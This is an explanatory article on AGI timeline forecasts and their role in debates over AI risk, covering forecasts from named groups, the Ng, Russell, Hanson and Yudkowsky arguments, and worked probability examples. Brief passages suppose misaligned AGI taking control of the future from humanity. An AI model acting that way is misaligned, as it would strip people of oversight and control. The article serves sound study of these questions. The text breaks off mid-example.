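# AGI timelines in arguments about AI risk

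## Timelines and the arguments that use them

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. As of late 2026, published estimates for AGI or something close to it range from 2027 to well past the middle of the century, and some forecasters say it may not arrive this century.

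Both sides of the dispute over AI risk use these estimates. Many researchers, philosophers and company heads think that advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale, in the worst case by taking control of the future away from humanity. They argue that AGI may come soon and that preparation cannot wait. Others think the worry is misplaced or premature, and reply that AGI is decades away and that present problems deserve the attention. How much a date supports either argument depends on which event the forecaster is predicting and on how the argument uses the date.

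### What people are forecasting

Definitions of AGI differ. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing for this by training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity by itself, according to the *Free Press Journal*'s *'It's Soon'* (2026). FutureSearch, a company that tracks how named forecasters change their minds, uses an economic definition, under which machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. A system might meet one of these definitions years before the other.

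Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term for this reason. In the first essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide* (2025), she used "human-level AI" instead. The phrase sounds vaguer, which Toner considers an advantage because it prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

The philosopher Toby Ord is more forgiving of the term AGI. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers who see the cloud from below can sensibly plan for poor visibility inside it, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it. Similarly, the concept of AGI is most useful from far away and becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, which Ord thinks is already happening. For example, a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best current systems should count as AGI. In Ord's comparison, superintelligence,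 meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, corresponds to standing above the cloud.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects and means AI capable enough to change civilisation. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He prefers this threshold for planning, since most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much. However, nobody could say exactly when AI had crossed it. A more precise threshold, such as AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, is easier to check, but the date AI reaches it depends on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, which may have little to do with the danger.

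Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. Toner calls the core of the problem "steerability", which she separates from the question of where to steer.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI and its effects on the world grow once AGI exists, whereas a timeline concerns when AGI arrives. Two people who both expect AGI in 2035 could disagree about whether superintelligence will follow a few months or decades later. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and so produce systems that are better at it.

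### A timeline as a probability distribution

In conversation people often give a timeline as a single year, but careful forecasters give a probability distribution. F(t) is the probability that AI reaches the stated threshold by the end of year t. It rises over time towards 1, or towards some lower number if the forecaster thinks AI may never reach the threshold. The mode is the single most likely year, where F rises most steeply. The median is the year at which F reaches 0.5. The 80% interval runs from the year at which F reaches 0.1 to the year at which it reaches 0.9.

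Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, publishes his whole distribution, and Ord uses it as his main example. The threshold is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Ord wrote, earlier in 2026, the mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach the threshold by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. (He has since moved to earlier dates, for reasons given below.)

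The figures are so far apart because the distribution starts abruptly at the present and has a long tail into the future. Ord divides it by US presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but the odds are still nearly two to one against it. The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, the scenario that made Kokotajlo known for short timelines, have the same shape. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

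Some disputes about timelines disappear when people state their full probability distributions. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Ord points out that both statements are true of his own distribution for transformative AI, which has its median in 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. The first person is emphasizing the early part of the distribution because it would matter most, and the second is emphasizing the later part because it is more likely.

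### The standard argument and its dates

The usual case for working on AI risk now has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People will at some point build AGI. (No date.)
2. They may build it by year Y. (A date.)
3. AGI is dangerous unless its developers have solved alignment. (No date.)
4. Preparation, including the solving of alignment, takes N years. (A length of time, which has no force until someone sets it beside a date.)
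5. So work should start now. (The conclusion. It follows if N years from now is close to Y or beyond it.)

Toner describes an earlier version of this reasoning. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. Preparing for it would require safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at the leading companies. This work could take years or decades, so they thought it had to begin at once.

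The premise is only that AGI may arrive by year Y, so a critic who replies that it probably will not has not denied the premise. The argument needs enough probability that AGI arrives before preparation is complete. If F(t) is the probability that AGI arrives by year t, a programme of preparation that starts in year s and takes N years has a probability F(s + N) of finishing too late. Waiting a further d years raises that probability to F(s + d + N). Ord puts about one chance in five on transformative AI within five years, and one in two by 2038. On his numbers, a five-year programme that starts in 2026 has about a 20% chance of finishing too late. Starting the same programme in 2033 raises the chance to 50%, an increase of about 30 percentage points. For someone whose median is much later than Ord's, the same delay would still raise the chance by whatever probability they place on arrival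 between 2031 and 2038.

The probability needed to justify action depends on the stakes, and some authors set it very low. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* offers a deliberately minimal version of the argument. Its premises are that humanity will eventually develop superintelligence, that the stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity will survive long afterwards, and that even a slow transition could gradually disempower people. The paper supports the first premise with claims much weaker than a forecast. No one can be sure, it argues, that superintelligence is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*,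 they disclaim special knowledge of the date but still conclude that humanity should react soon.

The evidence supports a modest claim about AGI timelines better than it supports any particular year. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reviews forecasts from five groups of experts and finds that every group had shortened its estimates. It also concludes that none of the forecasts is reliable enough to establish or rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

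The numbered list leaves out the assumption that early work will be useful. If people in 2040, with better knowledge of the systems they are working on, could do in one year what would take ten years today, then how long preparation takes is no reason to begin now.

The argument bears on three questions, and a forecast affects the answer to each differently. Whether the risk is serious depends mainly on whether people will build AGI and whether it would be dangerous without alignment. A misaligned AGI would still be dangerous if it arrived in 2060 instead of 2030, although the extra years could change how well prepared its developers are. A forecast matters directly to how urgent the risk is, because urgency depends on both when AGI will arrive and how long preparation will take.

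The expected date of AGI alone settles very little about how to respond to the risk. Hassabis expects AGI within two or three years and argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better. The Free Press Journal quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The AI Futures Project also expects drastic change within a few years, but concludes that the industry should pause.

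### How "long" timelines became short

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved so far that the terms "short timelines" and "long timelines" have changed meaning. Toner recalls an 8,500-word blog post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. A forecast summarised on Cold Takes, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's blog, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model as large as a human brain and when someone could afford it. It put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In those years, "short timelines" meant 10 to 20 years, while "long timelines" meant seeing no sign of very advanced AI within the next 30 years and concluding that people should ignore it and focus on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions.

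By 2025, many people with long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, a range that had once counted as short. Ord's example of a short timeline is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said early in 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ord's example of a long timeline is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

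Someone who expects human-level AI in 15 years, and considers that a long timeline, already accepts the date used in the older argument. If they still see no reason to start work, they must reject the claim of danger, the estimate of how long preparation takes, or the claim that early work is useful.

Toner's observation does not hold for everyone. A reader who replied to her essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that "long" timelines had become short only within technology circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". One anecdote is weak evidence, but broader surveys also support the reader's view. The median forecast from the expert panel described next is 24 years, longer than the 10 to 20 years Toner had in mind.

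### Forecasts in late 2026

That panel belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. Its latest published figures on AGI, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), come from a survey in April and May. The Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year in which they would agree if this happens. The median expert put the probability at 80%. The headline year of 2050 assumes that the panel does agree, so it corresponds to roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050, and a median without that condition would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Questions that ask panellists to predict the panel's own verdict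 are also easy to misread, and the Institute revised the report that introduced the panel after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out an error of this sort.

The AI Futures Project is at the other end. In August 2026 the group said explicitly that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. At the time, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the date earlier, and all of them now think such a system is likely to arrive in 2027.

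On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the average forecast of the time remaining until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year window, according to a chart Ord reproduces. Hassabis has also shortened his estimate. In December 2025 he spoke of five to ten years, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and by October 2026 he spoke of two to three.

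| Forecaster | Threshold | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists (80% likely) | Median 2050; 25% by 2039; 75% by 2065. Superforecasters' median: 2047 |
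| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, as Ord reports it | "AGI"; Ord does not give the wording of the question | None given | About 5 years away, down from about 50 |
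| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | None given | Two to three years |

Other forecasts give a date without defining what would count as meeting it. The investor Nathan Benaich closed the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), noted that Benaich didn't define the term and asked by what standard anyone could grade the prediction a year later. In the press, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on 19 November that experts said superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year.

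Differences in definition explain little of the gap between the forecasts of the Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. Outperforming top experts is a higher standard than outperforming the 90th percentile. The panel also requires that the system be on sale and affordable, and that most panellists agree it qualifies. These requirements push the panel's date back, but probably not by two decades. The timing of the survey matters more, because the panel answered six months before the evidence that changed the forecast of Kokotajlo's group.

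That evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the pace of work inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Their simplest extrapolations from the new figure put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They published in a hurry and said that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

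Outsiders cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Whether the extrapolation holds depends heavily on those bottlenecks. Mowshowitz shares the group's alarm, but in a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

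Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputes the fast forecasts more thoroughly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how those companies use AI in their own work. The tasks that AI completes reliably there are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and by his account the gap is widening. METR's estimate, however, concerns Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures. Naam therefore had little data on the company, so his evidence and METR's don't refute each other.

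Recent track records somewhat favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders tended to overestimate it, by a small margin. For example, the experts and superforecasters in the Institute's survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person three to four hours. Before the survey had closed, METR added a model to its chart that could do this for tasks of just over three hours. But eighteen months is a short record for judging a forecast about 2050, and forecasters known for short timelines have also had to revise them. FutureSearch found that Kokotajlo and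 his colleague Eli Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025, though they pulled them forward again in early 2026.

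## The objection that AGI is too far off to worry about

In February 2015 a reporter interviewed Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, about the fear that AI could wipe out the human race (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). Ng said he didn't work "on preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work "on combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in a few hundred years Mars might be crowded and polluted and people might be dying there, but working on that now isn't productive. Evil AI, he said, was likewise "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

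Ng repeated the comparison for years, usually without the explanation. Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference in March 2016, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." This short form sounds like ridicule, but in the original Ng was arguing about where effort does some good, and he allowed that AI might one day be dangerous. He also told the 2016 audience that he didn't object to committees studying the question, although he didn't want to sit on one.

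The objection from distance is that AI risk needs no attention now because AGI is far away. A careful critic could argue that AGI may well be dangerous when it comes, but that it is probably many decades off. On this view, nobody knows how AGI will work, so most safety research done today will be about the wrong kind of system. People closer to the time will have better tools, more money and real systems to examine, and progress will be gradual enough for them to see trouble coming. Until then, the talent and money that would go into safety research could help people whom existing AI is already harming.

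The critic has given three reasons to wait: early work is useless, later work will be cheaper and better informed, and present harms deserve attention first. Each could be true even if the others are false. The critic can hold all three without denying the danger, so describing the danger more vividly is a poor reply. For example, if early work achieves nothing, that remains true however high the stakes are.

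### Whether early work can help

Ng thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He gave the example of machine translation, where the best systems were trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Translation software has since become much better, which weakens the example, although AI systems still learn from far more text than any person reads. If AGI needs a different design, research on today's systems may not apply to it.

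Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start worrying about a problem depends on both when it will occur and how long it takes to prepare a solution and put it in place. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. Russell also rejected the comparison with Mars, because researchers are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He suggested comparing AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

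The asteroid analogy is a good answer to the view that we can ignore a disaster just because it is far in the future. It is less useful for showing that early work would achieve anything, because astronomers would know what was coming, when it would arrive and roughly what they had to do to it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made this reply in *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), a review of the book from which Russell drew his article. In Hanson's version, the actual warning is that some "thing" will "interact" with us in some way at some future time, and that we will know a lot more about it a decade beforehand. He compared it to hearing about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons in 1500, when the best response would have been to collect general resources and wait.

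Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that people have already found things to do. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he points to three research agendas, including one from 2016 by Dario Amodei and five colleagues. He adds that anyone who thinks those papers are worthless should spend two hours by the clock trying to think of something better before announcing that nothing can be done. He also complains that people who say an AGI disaster is coming and nobody can prepare for it mostly seem relaxed, when they ought to be alarmed.

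Ng said he couldn't see anything productive to work on. A research agenda that lists specific problems may not be useful, but it at least gives him something to disagree with. Hanson's position is harder to answer because he can grant that early work has some value and still think later work has much more.

### The case for waiting

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts, Hanson agreed that AI will deserve a fair bit of effort at some point. But he doubted the value of doing the work long before anyone knows how the systems will be built, how they will fit into the economy or who will sell them to whom. He asked his interviewers to imagine telling people in the year 1000 to deal with social media addiction or nuclear war, starting by building a field of experts. He said that building a field makes sense only if the time it takes roughly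 matches the time left before someone needs it.

Spending money early also means giving up investment returns. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) pointed out that money invested now will buy far more analysis later. At a return of 5% a year, for example, a million dollars becomes about 1.6 million in ten years.

Hanson bases his position mainly on a prediction that many competing suppliers will sell AI systems of similar ability that improve gradually, so people can deal with most problems as they appear. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. Hanson acknowledges that his argument depends on this prediction. If a single system suddenly leapt ahead of everything else, a scenario known as "foom", people could influence it only beforehand, and since they wouldn't know when it was coming, they would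 have to start now. He thinks foom is unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. One of his examples is the best available locomotive, whose performance has climbed fairly smoothly since about 1800, with few big jumps.

### What a delay costs

Let T be the number of years until AGI arrives, L the lead time (the years that preparation takes) and d the years people wait before starting. The chance that they finish too late is P(T < d + L).

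Suppose, with invented figures, that preparation takes 15 years and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 30% chance of arriving within 25. People who start today then have a 10% chance of finishing too late, and people who wait ten years have a 30% chance. The delay matters in the 20% of cases where AGI arrives between 15 and 25 years from now. In 10% of cases, even an immediate start would be too late, and in the remaining 70%, AGI does not arrive within 25 years, so the delay does no harm.

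This leaves out Hanson's point that people will know more later. If ten years of progress elsewhere cut the work from 15 years to 5, people who waited would finish in year 15, the same as people who started today. If it cut the work only to 10 years, they would finish in year 20, with a 10% to 30% chance of being late. To avoid any added risk, each year of waiting has to take at least a year off the remaining work. That condition is hard to meet because some lessons come only to people already working on the problem, and extra money does little to speed up steps that must happen in sequence, such as negotiating a treaty and then setting up the inspections.

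Starting early also has disadvantages. Let V be the value of finishing preparation in time, which depends on how likely a disaster would be without preparation and how much preparation would reduce that likelihood. In the illustration, waiting ten years loses 0.2 × V, so it is worthwhile if it saves more than that. Someone who thinks the danger is slight will assign V a small value and may prefer to wait, whenever they expect AGI to arrive.

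An average forecast can hide the chance that AGI arrives early. Hanson gives the example of someone who expects AGI in 200 years on average. If it is equally likely to appear in any given year, the chance is half a percent next year, which Hanson calls pretty high. The chance is about 7% within 15 years and 12% within 25, so delaying safety work by ten years still adds between four and five percentage points to the risk of finishing late. But if progress is smooth and AGI will take 200 years, give or take 10%, both chances are zero and waiting adds no risk. Hanson thinks the smooth case is closer to the truth.

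Few forecasters still expect AGI to take close to two centuries. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median is 2050, in effect give it about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. That is a higher probability for the next 13 years than the invented forecaster gave for the next 15.

### Waiting for a sign

Nobody can know T or L in advance, which makes it hard to follow the rule the calculation seems to suggest, which is to start work when the time left (T) has shrunk to the time needed (L). Russell's asteroid project starts at once because L is unknown. In the illustration, if preparation took 25 years instead of 15, even people who started today would have a 30% chance of being late. Someone who can't estimate T may instead assume that there must still be time because AGI doesn't feel close.

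Yudkowsky's essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. When students were in groups of three, five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people were afraid of looking foolish. Visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false, but an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicts that there will be signs of AGI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign until AGI is actually running.

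Yudkowsky's historical evidence is that even inventors have misjudged how close they were. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a fission chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky grants that people had also called flight distant when it was. But he worries that not knowing how to build something feels much the same two years beforehand as fifty years beforehand.

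Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was a robot putting away the dishes without breaking any. The other concerned Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80 or 90% in two years. Within months one had reached about 70%, which was still consistent with the prediction. But he had already concluded from the silence that the panel's confidence about the next few decades didn't come from any model of progress.

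Two famous surprises don't tell us how often experts are surprised. Hanson's evidence on the pace of innovation is broader, though it is mostly about other technologies. He and Yudkowsky draw opposite lessons from the same kind of survey result. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which AI researchers thought machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people in 121 years, but every *task* in 44. He concludes that they were guessing. Hanson mentions a similar mismatch and takes it as a reason to distrust the earlier date. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the researchers who gave the later date may have pushed it back to be consistent with their earlier answers about individual occupations.

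Events since 2017 partly fit Yudkowsky's essay. AI has passed many milestones, and none has settled the argument. But he also expected people to feel free to say AGI was ten years off only when it was very close. By 2025 people in technology circles commonly said this, so either AGI is very close or he was wrong on that point.

Anyone who proposes waiting for a sign that AGI is near before working on AI risk needs to say what the sign is and how much time it would leave. Waiting works only if that is at least as much time as the work requires. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, has proposed watching for "canaries", developments that would give early warning. A critic replied in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that this depends on ample time between these developments and AGI, which other experts doubt. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency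 on AI risk*, a LessWrong post, raises the similar concern that by the time human-level AI has made the difficulty of alignment obvious, superintelligence may be close. A commenter on that post asked what should prompt people to start using saved resources on the work if progress is gradual.

Yudkowsky doubts that most people who say they will work on alignment "later" have a plan for doing so. When his organisation, MIRI, was short of money, he noticed that people who had planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" when that year came. He advises anyone who means to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down and publishing their best current plan. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who hold off will do nothing "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

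### Inferring safety from ignorance

Some people treat uncertainty about when AGI will arrive as a reason not to worry. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that nobody can predict anything about a situation, so it will be fine. He says people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years. Ng came close to this argument in 2015 when he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, that he didn't know, and that it was too far away to work on.

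Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility" like every other future one might imagine. By "distant" he meant unlikely more than far off, so his objection was not quite that AGI is too far away to worry about. Alexander asks what Cowen would think if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what was going to happen. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want, including to kill everyone, but the chance of that wouldn't therefore be 1%, because the items aren't equally likely. Base rates don't help much either. Past inventions haven't wiped out humanity, but on Alexander's telling, earlier human species died out when more intelligent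 ones succeeded them.

He is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but it doesn't show danger either. His rule that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance is also questionable. Applied to dates, it would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance of arriving within thirty, which is consistent only if AGI has no chance of arriving in between. Anyone who uses a particular distribution therefore has to argue for it. But an uncertain person will usually put at least some probability on the early years, and even a modest amount makes delay risky.

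### Present harms first

Someone could accept that early work has value and still think that the people AI is harming today come first. Ng has also argued this, complaining in 2017 that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the much more serious problem of job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this objection called the Distraction Argument. It holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. These effects, the argument goes, draw attention away from harms such as misinformation, loss of privacy and biased algorithms.

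They found little support for the claim that concern about existential risk draws attention away from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, for instance, and the governor of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. They allowed for some trade-offs, since removing biased text from training data might do nothing about existential risk. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but readers can check most of this evidence. However, they can't tell from it how much attention present harms would have received otherwise. Public attention can also grow to cover both subjects, whereas a researcher who spends more time on one this year has less for the other.

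If the Distraction Argument worked, it would work just as well with AGI five years away. It becomes an objection about AGI being far off only when someone adds that work on the future problem can be put off and work on the present one can't. Whether work on the future problem can be put off depends again on how T compares with L.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The dispute between Hanson and Russell is an example of a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge illustrated this with a British royal commission from the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

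Hanson is concerned that people have too little information early on, so those planning for AGI now may be worrying about the equivalent of dust. Russell's concern is that people will have less influence later. He wants the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives. Hanson calls this a huge and expensive change, and it is likely to become more expensive as more of the economy depends on such machines. Collingridge recommended making choices that would let people discover a mistake soon and correct it cheaply, rather than trying to predict better.

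The objection from distance succeeds if early work is useless, or if AGI will almost certainly not arrive before work started later would be finished. A late median isn't enough, since a forecaster whose median is 2060 may still see a real chance of AGI in the 2030s. If the date is less certain, waiting can still be better when people learn fast enough from progress elsewhere or get a clear sign at least L years ahead, provided they then act and can still change the technology. Ng believed in 2015 that the danger was probably centuries away, and given that belief, he was right to work on something else. Very few forecasts published in 2026 would support that belief. Hanson's argument has held up better because it relies on gradual progress as well as late dates. It is more convincing for fixing a flaw in a particular design, which can wait until the design exists, than for negotiating an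 international agreement, which may take decades whatever the design.

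## How much danger remains if AGI arrives late

In her essay "Why I am not an AI doomer", the blogger Sarah Constantin agreed that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She doubted only that AGI would arrive soon and that developers would reach it by making language models bigger. Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher, wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that she should have picked a different title.

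The title is fair if a "doomer" is someone who expects to live to see the disaster. But on the claims Constantin accepts, AGI arriving late only postpones the disaster. It would become less likely only if people used the extra years to make AGI safer, or never built it.

The case for concern can be made without predicting when AGI will arrive. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) outlined the usual argument before listing the gaps she saw in it. Its premises begin "If superhuman AI systems are built" and don't specify when. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* assumes even less. It bases its argument on how much power people gain by developing AI and how quickly human power has grown in the past, and the argument applies whether takeoff is fast or slow.

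### The minimal argument

Richard Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) makes the minimal argument described earlier, which needs only a 1% chance of superintelligence within a decade. He wrote it because other philosophers kept dismissing AI risk, and he couldn't tell whether they thought the probability was negligible or thought people should ignore even a non-negligible risk.

If everyone learned that superintelligence could not arrive before 2060, Chappell's premises about eventual arrival, the stakes and gradual disempowerment would still hold. But he concludes that precautions are urgent partly because people should not neglect credible near-term risks, and that premise would no longer apply. Anyone who still wanted to start immediately would have to argue instead that the precautions need a long lead time.

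An AI researcher who comments as fergusq argued that the 1% figure is too high. Superintelligence might appear in any of a great many decades, fergusq reasoned, so the chance for each one is far below 1% unless there is evidence to raise it. Fergusq sees almost no such evidence for the coming decade, arguing that current language models can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently, and that most of the ideas behind them are old. According to fergusq, the only major innovation of the past decade was the transformer, the 2017 design on which most language models are based.

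Someone with this starting point is predicting that superintelligence won't arrive in any period people plan for, which is a much stronger claim than that it will arrive late. If people are certain to build it eventually and every decade is equally likely, a chance below 1% per decade means the possible arrival dates span more than a thousand years. At 0.1% per decade, the chance of superintelligence by 2100 is about 0.7%.

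Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that follows extraordinary progress, when a fair number of experts think more of the same could soon produce it, than in other decades. He thought it would be incredible to deny that the present ranks among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He also thought that if superintelligence doesn't follow such progress within a century, it is probably impossible. His reply therefore supports arrival some time this century at least as well as it supports arrival within a decade.

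Fergusq answered with the example of Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. The field must have seemed to them to be moving incredibly fast, yet the first general-purpose digital computer was a century away. Chappell said that they could have thought rapid progress unusually likely in their time and still been about 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle. The example also fits a forecast of late arrival better than it fits fergusq's, because the computer did eventually arrive.

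David Mathers, another commenter, made a rougher calculation. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the next hundred years, spreading that evenly gives each decade 2.5%. He cut the figure for the coming decade by a factor of five, to 0.5%, and still thought that worth worrying about, though he allowed that 25% might be far too high. A third commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that nobody can test such numbers, because if the decade passes without AGI, a person who said 2% and a person who said 0.002% can both feel they were right. This objection is correct, and it applies equally to fergusq's "way less than 1%".

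### Two forecasters

Chappell's argument is meant to show only that the danger deserves urgent investigation and precautions. To work out how much less danger there is if AGI arrives late, we also need to know how dangerous it would be if it came early and if it came late. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives before 2040 and q the chance that it arrives between 2040 and 2100. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if it arrives early and b the chance if it arrives late. The total risk from AGI built this century is then pa + qb.

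In a hypothetical example, forecaster A gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 20% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2100. Forecaster B gives 10% and 60%. The example assumes that catastrophe follows 10% of early arrivals and 4% of late ones.

- A's total is 0.7 × 10% + 0.2 × 4% = 7.8%.
- B's total is 0.1 × 10% + 0.6 × 4% = 3.4%.

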